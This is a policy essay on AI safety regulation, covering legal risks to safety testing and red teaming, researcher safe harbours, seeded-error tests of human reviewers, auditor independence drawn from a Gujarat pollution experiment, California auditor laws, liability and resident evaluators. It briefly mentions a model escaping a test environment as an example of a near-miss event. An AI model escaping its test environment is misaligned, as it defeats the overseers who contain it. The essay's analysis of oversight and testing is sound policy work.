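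A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. SB 53 similarly counts a developer's revenue together with its affiliates' when applying its $500 million threshold.

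The more serious objection is that a small company may build something dangerous. If many firms could make a model that could help someone develop a biological weapon, a law covering only the biggest spenders would miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own. Distillation strengthens the objection because it lets a small firm benefit from a large one's spending.

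SB 53 already combines rules based on models with rules based on companies. Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations brings a company under the law, and some of the duties then concern the company's conduct, such as how it protects whistleblowers. But the company's safety framework has to cover only its models above that threshold. A large developer can release a smaller model that is just as dangerous without including it in the framework, and SB 53 encourages but doesn't require the developer to report that model's critical safety incidents.

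## Laws that make safety testing a legal risk

Some safety tests may break the law, which adds to the risk that pre-release testing misses dangers. A developer may commit a crime by testing whether its image model can produce child sexual abuse material. An outside researcher who probes a chatbot for flaws may violate computer-misuse law or the company's terms of service. Competition law may also discourage rival developers from agreeing on safety measures.

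### Testing models for child abuse images

Creating or possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries, and the ban generally covers realistic images made with AI. There are strong reasons for this ban. Offenders use AI to make new images of real victims and to blackmail children, and the large number of fake images makes it harder for police to find children who are being abused. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British charity that works to remove such images, found more AI-generated images of this kind in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

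*Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes who may possess or create child sexual abuse material under American law. AI developers generally may not possess it and may never create it. Reporting hotlines may possess it but not create it, so they can't test a model directly either. Law enforcement agencies may do both, but they might lack the money or technical skill to test AI models.

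When testers check a model's safeguards against producing illegal images, the legal risk is greatest for the tests from which the developer would learn most, because a tester who finds a fault may have created an illegal image. If the safeguards hold, the tester creates no such image, though a prosecutor might still call the test an attempt.

Pfefferkorn's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Stanford researchers interviewed 52 people between mid-2024 and early 2025 to study how American institutions were responding to these images. The researchers found that legal risk was hindering tests at mainstream AI companies. Kale and colleagues report that some developers test substitutes and others avoid the subject entirely. The interviews can't show how many companies do each, since the 52 people also included teachers, police officers, legislators and victims.

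Some companies do test for child sexual exploitation material. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that Anthropic said its own experts do this testing, but the company didn't explain how. Few companies discuss the subject publicly, possibly because they fear the legal consequences.

### What the substitutes miss

Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, suggests that developers assume a model that can depict both children and adult nudity can combine the two. Developers can check each ability separately without creating anything illegal.

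Experiments with harmless subjects support the inference. Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blond people in glasses. The models could still produce a picture of a blond person in glasses. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about a model trained after her team had filtered out about 94% of the images of children. It could still depict a child wearing glasses, so removing most of the risky training data is evidently not enough.

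These substitutes can show that a model needs safeguards, but they are much weaker evidence that the safeguards work. A filter that blocks a harmless stand-in may fail on the real material, or on a request that an experienced offender has disguised. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The Tech Coalition's industry guide, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, recommends tests that reflect how offenders really behave "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries", but a tester often can't do both for this material.

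Developers can ask an authorised partner to check some of their work, but this is slow. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his team has to wait for partners' feedback when a model doesn't perform as expected. He said Thorn would do more testing itself if it were clearer which parts of the work were legally risky.

The text of the law is the obstacle to creating the images, while legal uncertainty is the obstacle to much of the related work. Prosecutors may not want to charge an honest developer, but only their discretion protects the developer, and few employees would risk being charged with such a serious crime. Not testing also carries legal risks. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, argues that providers can face criminal liability for what their users generate and that precautions can reduce the risk.

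Legal protection for safety testing wouldn't make every company test its models. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is much interested in making its model safer.

### Britain's testing defence

On 12 November 2025 the British government proposed to let authorised testers check AI models for these abilities. Companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk", wrote the Home Office minister Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The proposal became sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. It is meant to work as follows:

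1. Ministers write regulations that create a defence to listed offences, and Parliament votes on them.
2. The Secretary of State authorises particular testers, with conditions and possibly a fee. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates.
3. An authorised tester may investigate whether someone built a technology to create prohibited material, or whether anyone could use it that way.
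4. If the tester breaks the conditions, the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations may also make a breach a crime punishable by a fine.

The defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images of adults made without their consent.

The two sections took effect on 29 June 2026, but they only let ministers write regulations, and ministers do not appear to have done so yet. Until they do, a developer in Britain runs the same risk as before. The government promised to convene experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protections for testers' wellbeing, which are reasonable to settle first.

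Another part of the same Act, which took full effect that day, makes it a crime to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images, unless the maker took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use on people who haven't consented. Testing is an obvious reasonable step. A developer can lawfully test for images of adults with volunteers who consent, but has no such option for images of children.

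The government deliberately made the defence narrow, because offenders would claim to be doing research if that were enough to avoid conviction. Requiring authorisation beforehand prevents an offender from inventing a research project after an arrest. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* also mentions the risk that an approved tester might seriously breach its safety conditions. But this caution may also mean that an independent researcher or a small company never gets permission.

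Testing also remains voluntary. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025).

### American proposals

The United States has no federal equivalent. Riana Pfefferkorn, a co-author of the Stanford study, told Mithani that Congress could help most by passing a narrow safe harbour, which would protect people from legal action if they met its conditions. It could cover only a company's employees and contractors, to keep out offenders posing as testers. Kale and colleagues similarly want vetted institutions to be able to evaluate models securely.

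The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute such tests, but a later administration could withdraw it. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would be hard to extend to the whole industry. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but the exemption doesn't protect anyone from federal charges.

Pfefferkorn has found that some people in Congress see a safe harbour as a favour to large technology companies, which they think deserve punishment. A law could answer this objection by protecting only the test. A company that found a fault and released the model anyway would still be liable for the result.

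### Researchers outside the company

An outsider testing a chatbot for other kinds of harm rarely needs to create anything illegal, but the company may not want the test. The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or beyond what they were authorised to do, and it allows civil lawsuits. It's unclear whether this covers someone with an ordinary account who persuades a chatbot to break its rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) warns that developers could use the Act to sue researchers, though it acknowledges that the legal analysis is complicated.

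The legal risk to researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has shrunk. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that merely violating a website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act, in a case brought by academics who wanted to use fictitious accounts to test job sites for discrimination. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging "good-faith security research", but companies can still sue, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. The remaining problem is mostly uncertainty and fear of being sued, which can deter a graduate student who can't afford a lawyer.

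The anti-circumvention rule in section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Security researchers have an exemption, which the US Copyright Office reviews every three years. In 2024 the Office recommended against a new exemption for research into bias and other harmful output from AI. It concluded that an exemption wouldn't help because the researchers' problems came from AI companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201. That finding suggests the law is a smaller obstacle than researchers feared, although a court might disagree.

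Companies' terms of service are a more practical problem. They commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which many safety tests try to do. The obstacle here is a contract rather than a statute, and the company can enforce it by closing the researcher's account, without going to court.

### Safe harbours for researchers

In ordinary computer security, a company can reduce the legal risk of testing by publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy that says which systems outsiders may test and how. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, the company has time to fix it, and the researcher can then publish. In return, the company promises not to sue. The policy also affects liability under computer-misuse law, because someone who tests within it has the company's authorisation. In 2020 the US government ordered most civilian federal agencies to adopt such policies.

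Longpre and colleagues propose two similar commitments for AI. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend accounts for such research. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't exclude its critics. Researchers could also appeal against a suspension.

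A company that promises not to sue safety testers can waive only its own claims, so the promise doesn't protect them from criminal prosecution. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that governments issue clear guidance, and create safe harbours where appropriate, for tests that might produce illegal content.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing or publishing, whether legally, such as by suing them, or technically, such as by closing their accounts. The evaluators must not misuse confidential user data, use their findings to threaten the company or deliberately endanger the public, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But each developer writes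 its own criteria for choosing evaluators, and the promise does not protect researchers it turns down.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. Like the Code, it depends on the developer's consent. Researchers most need protection when a developer does not consent, and a statute could protect them in those cases.

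An unconditional exemption for safety testing would be easy to abuse. A thief caught stealing user data could claim to have been testing security, and a competitor could send millions of requests in the name of evaluation and use the replies to train its own model. A genuine test may look like an attack at first, and a provider that keeps few records for privacy reasons will find it even harder to tell the two apart. Conditions on what researchers do with their findings help more than conditions on their intentions, because a court can check whether someone reported a flaw or tried to sell it.

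### Agreements between competitors

Some safety measures work only if several developers adopt them, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. Developers could agree to pause together, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar ban.

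The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Companies that tell one another about a new way to defeat safeguards remain free to compete. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Competition law evidently didn't prevent the agreement it announced in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities.

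An agreement to delay new models is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy, and a safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A lawyer for an AI company would have to take that ruling seriously, although a court might treat a short pause for a specific test differently.

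The text of the law and past rulings are therefore a real obstacle to a general pause, while the problem for shared tests and common standards is mostly uncertainty. The American agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, leaving companies with less guidance. A joint statement on AI by the American, British and EU competition authorities in July 2024 offered no guidance on safety agreements, but warned that the authorities would closely examine claims that letting products work together would harm privacy or security. Companies can ask about a specific plan before they adopt it, through a business review letter from the Justice Department or informal guidance from the European Commission. There is little public evidence of how often fear of competition law has stopped a safety agreement, and companies that don't want to slow down have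 an obvious reason to cite that fear.

The car industry shows why regulators are reluctant to grant a broad exemption. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the technology, and the companies settled without admitting the charge. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers with a general exemption could likewise agree not to exceed a weak safeguard, or set a standard that only the largest developers could afford.

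The Commission told the carmakers that some of their technical cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid, raised no competition concerns. Regulators could likewise tell AI developers which shared tests raise no concerns. Developers who want a pause would take less legal risk by jointly asking the government to require one than by agreeing to it privately. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that restricts competition, and a pause required by statute would also bind developers that refused to sign a private agreement.

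## Legal designs that measure whether a safeguard works

Removing the legal risks of safety testing would let more people test AI systems, but it wouldn't make anyone do so or make the results reliable. Some legal designs require or reward evidence that a safeguard works. They range from planting errors in a reviewer's caseload to stationing outside evaluators in AI companies. The best evidence for any of them comes from a randomised experiment on pollution audits in India.

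### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airport security staff look at X-ray images all day and almost never see a bomb, so their employer can't judge them by how many they find. Many airports therefore use software that inserts false threats:

1. The software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag.
2. The screener stops the bag or lets it through.
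3. The software reveals that the threat was false and records whether the screener caught it.

The airport can then calculate detection rates and retrain screeners who miss too many threats. The false images also help keep staff alert, because people tend to miss things they rarely see.

An employer could run a similar seeded test on recruiters who check its hiring software. Suppose it secretly plants 200 wrong rejections among their ordinary cases over a few months, and they catch 150. Their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% margin of error of

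1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 percentage points either way. With only 20 planted errors the margin would be 19 points, so a small employer would learn much less.

The employer also needs to include cases that the software got right, to measure how often recruiters wrongly overturn them. If 5% of the software's decisions are wrong and recruiters correct 75% of those, review reduces total errors only if recruiters overturn fewer than about 3.9% of the correct decisions. Colorado accepts evidence of a reviewer's time, authority and expertise, but a reviewer can have all three and still not reduce errors.

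Anthropic's test of its coding agent is good evidence that planted errors reveal things ordinary records don't. The high approval rate in its records couldn't show how many dangerous commands people would miss.

A seeded test's main weakness is that its result depends on which errors someone plants. If 100 of the 200 wrong rejections are obvious and 100 are subtle, recruiters could reach 75% by catching all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones. An employer that designs its own test can raise its score by planting a larger share of obvious errors, so someone independent should choose the errors. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers may also learn to expect errors and catch more than they normally would.

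*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests as ways to assess compliance with the AI Act's oversight duties. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that a stop button exists and that someone has told the overseer about automation bias. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed and corrected its mistakes. Such tests require experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update. Some errors, such as unfair decisions, are also hard to plant in a test because people disagree about what is unfair.

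Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then an empirical test if the checklist results are unclear. That would save money, but an employer with a perfect checklist score and inattentive reviewers might never face a test. A regulator could catch some of these employers by also testing a random sample of those that pass the checklist.

### Evidence before use

A test of staff who already use a system may find a problem only after the system has harmed people. Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require government agencies to produce evidence before they adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. If the agency planned to rely on human review, it would have to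 show that the review works and that the algorithm improves staff's decisions. It would then publish the justification, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could use the algorithm.

Such a rule would put the burden of proof on the agency. Green finds that policymakers who call for human oversight rarely cite evidence that it works, and those who do discuss the evidence usually express doubts.

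The proposal is untested, but researchers have shown that it's possible to collect this kind of evidence in advance. The European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending involved no real job applicants or borrowers. If an agency's staff followed discriminatory advice as readily as the professionals in that experiment, the agency would have to fix the algorithm, because it could no longer argue that staff would correct the advice.

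The main drawback is delay, which is harmful if the existing system is worse. Suppose caseworkers wrongly decide 2,000 of 10,000 benefit claims a year, and an algorithm with human review would reduce that to 1,200. If collecting evidence and getting approval takes a year, the delay leads to 800 more wrong decisions. An agency could shorten the wait by running the algorithm alongside its staff without letting it affect any claims.

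Public approval could also become a formality, since few people will read a statistical report on benefit decisions. The evidence will go out of date as the software and staff change, so an agency would still need to run seeded tests after adoption.

### The Gujarat experiment

Outside auditors can provide useful evidence only if they report what they find. Many pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat didn't, despite rules that looked strict. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to commission a yearly report from an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure emissions. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

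But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably making up their measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to the new system for two years. It had four parts:

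1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

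Auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit under the old system, and were 80% less likely to do so under the new one. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that reporting improved because of the incentives rather than because the auditors were better.

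The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, back-checks alone would be a weak incentive if a plant could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. The reform also made no significant difference to how many plants avoided audits altogether. Roughly 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year, some claiming that the rule didn't apply to them. New York City has the same problem with employers that don't publish bias audits.

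Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to the nonprofit 3ie (2019), which funded the study.

### California's laws on AI auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of a company's compliance with state AI law without registering. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies are not required to hire these organizations.

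Virginia had already enacted a law in April to license similar organisations, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* nevertheless calls California's framework the first in the nation.

California's laws contain almost none of what Duflo and colleagues tested.

| Gujarat's experiment | California's laws |
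|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | The company can choose its auditor |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | The company can pay the auditor, but payment to a verification organization can't depend on the result |
| Independent back-checks of 20% of readings | None required, though the agency may investigate reports of misconduct |
| Higher pay for accuracy | None, though an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration |

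The ban on paying auditors for a particular result helps, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. California relies mainly on professional standards, conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of removal, much as Gujarat did before the experiment. For example, auditors must not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards.

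The laws require auditors to state what they couldn't assess and to keep their supporting documents for ten years, which would help anyone who later repeated their work. The agency can also add professional standards, though it's unclear whether it could use that power to require back-checks.

The legislature also changed what an audit covers. In one draft of SB 813, an audit assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final text, an audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a version from the summer in which a state commission would have written standards, including one on whether a system's risk was appropriate for its use. The final law has no such commission. An audit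 of internal controls could find that a company fully follows its SB 53 framework without establishing whether its model is dangerous.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when expectations are defined. She considers the laws a small step in that direction and expects more compulsory audits later. If legislators make audits compulsory, they could add central payment and back-checks at the same time.

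Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for the most advanced models because few organisations can test them, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, suggests in its comments on a proposed federal law that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. The proposed law would require a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block the model. The developer could also release it if the evaluator missed a deadline, so an understaffed evaluator would provide very little protection.

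### Liability and records of harm

A legislature can also leave the choice of safeguards to companies and make them pay for the harm they cause. Companies then have a reason to look for precautions that no rule mentions. But this incentive depends on how courts treat a company that followed the rules and still caused harm.

An early draft of SB 813 would have made certification a defence in a lawsuit over injury or property damage caused by an AI system. A later draft would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to the usual rule in American negligence law, where obeying a safety statute is evidence of care but a court can still find that a reasonable company would have done more.

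The argument for a full defence is that it would make companies' legal position clear and give them a strong reason to pay for a voluntary audit. But once a company had its certificate, it would have much less reason to fix a danger that the auditor had missed. The final wording gives companies less reason to get audited but more reason to keep looking for problems afterwards. That seems better while AI audits are new and nobody knows how much they miss.

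Regulators can also set a limit on the recorded harm itself, as they did with *Salmonella* in American meat plants. Contamination fell, though it's unclear how much of the drop came from the limits.

Both approaches work best for frequent harms. Suppose a company's delivery robots injure 400 people a year, and a new sensor reduces that to 200. The regulator can see the improvement within a year, and the company saves money on compensation. But suppose one AI developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 2% chance. The first has about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years, and the second about 82%, so even a decade of data would give the regulator very little evidence about which company was safer.

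Compensation also has an upper limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and the first developer is worth $20 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion a year (1% of $1 trillion), but the developer's owners can expect to lose at most $200 million a year (1% of $20 billion). If they care only about money, they won't pay for a precaution that costs more than that, even if it would eliminate the danger. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but only up to the amount insurers could cover.

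Regulators can get more information about rare disasters by counting less serious events, such as a model escaping from a test environment without hurting anyone, as long as all companies look equally hard for them.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

For rare catastrophes, a regulator needs to see how a company works before anything goes wrong. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law in November that would place evaluators inside frontier developers. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

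A resident evaluator could see what a pre-release test misses, such as a change made after release or an unmonitored training run. Staff may also mention to the evaluator a problem that they would never put in a report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides a precedent by permanently stationing inspectors at each operating nuclear plant.

Evaluators may become too sympathetic to the company they evaluate. In 2009, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Such deference is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is meant to control. It would help to move evaluators between companies, pay them from public funds, and have a second team repeat some of their work.

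Amodei's political critics accuse him of a different form of capture, in which a leading company asks for rules that would protect it from competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn that accusation before.

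Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals.

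It is reasonable to suspect that large AI companies support new duties out of self-interest, because compliance costs can favour them. If the duties cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of it, and one with $500 million would spend 10%. But a company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad, and a revenue threshold could exempt smaller firms. In September, Sacks described an alternative that leaves safety to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Developers have at least as strong an interest in that arrangement as in the new duties.

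Anthropic's June proposals, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, would give independent evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluators would publish a review saying where they disagreed with the developer and would generally be free to publish their concerns. But the proposals have each developer hire its own evaluator, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Legislators could keep the access and the freedom to publish, but have the government choose and pay the evaluators.

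### Cheap compliance

AI may soon do much of the work that makes regulation expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to run safety tests, watch for incidents, write transparency reports, train employees and correspond with regulators. This would particularly help smaller companies, which find compliance costs harder to bear. Some costs would remain because software can't, for example, physically guard a data centre or shorten a compulsory waiting period such as the one Amodei proposes.

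O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, propose that some safety laws take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. They call this an automatability trigger. It would let a legislature agree on a strict rule now without imposing high costs too early, but the public would not have the rule's protection until the law took effect.

The same technology can also make empty compliance cheap. Suppose a serious risk assessment costs $200,000 and a token one that looks just as good costs $20,000. If AI reduces these costs to $20,000 and $200, a company that cheats saves $19,800 instead of $180,000. This reduces the incentive to cheat if the company cares only about the cost of the assessment. But a serious assessment may find a defect that costs $2 million to fix, and a company that would rather not find it can now buy a convincing token assessment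 for $200.

Regulators would also find it harder to recognise a token effort. A reviewer's notes about a particular job applicant used to be fairly good evidence that the reviewer had read the file, but a language model can write such notes for thousands of applicants at almost no cost. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that using a compliance tool properly could itself count as evidence of compliance. That would be sensible for a tool that tests a safeguard, but risky for one that only describes it. An automatability trigger has the same problem if it depends on whether AI can produce the required reports, because it could take effect before AI can do the testing those reports are supposed to describe.

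*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 online tools that help companies work out their duties under the AI Act. It tested eight of them on the same six cases, including a CV-screening system and a spam filter. The tools often simplified or left out important duties, and they covered cybersecurity and data governance less well than risk classification. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on them may create "a false sense of compliance". Only two of the 12 tools used AI and most were simple questionnaires, so the study can't show how well a capable AI agent would do.

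O'Keefe and Frazier argue that automated compliance works best if regulators automate their own work too. A regulator that uses AI only to read more reports may just receive more of them. It would learn more by using AI to repeat companies' tests on a random sample of their systems, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. The law would have to require companies to give the regulator access to the same version of each system that they had tested.
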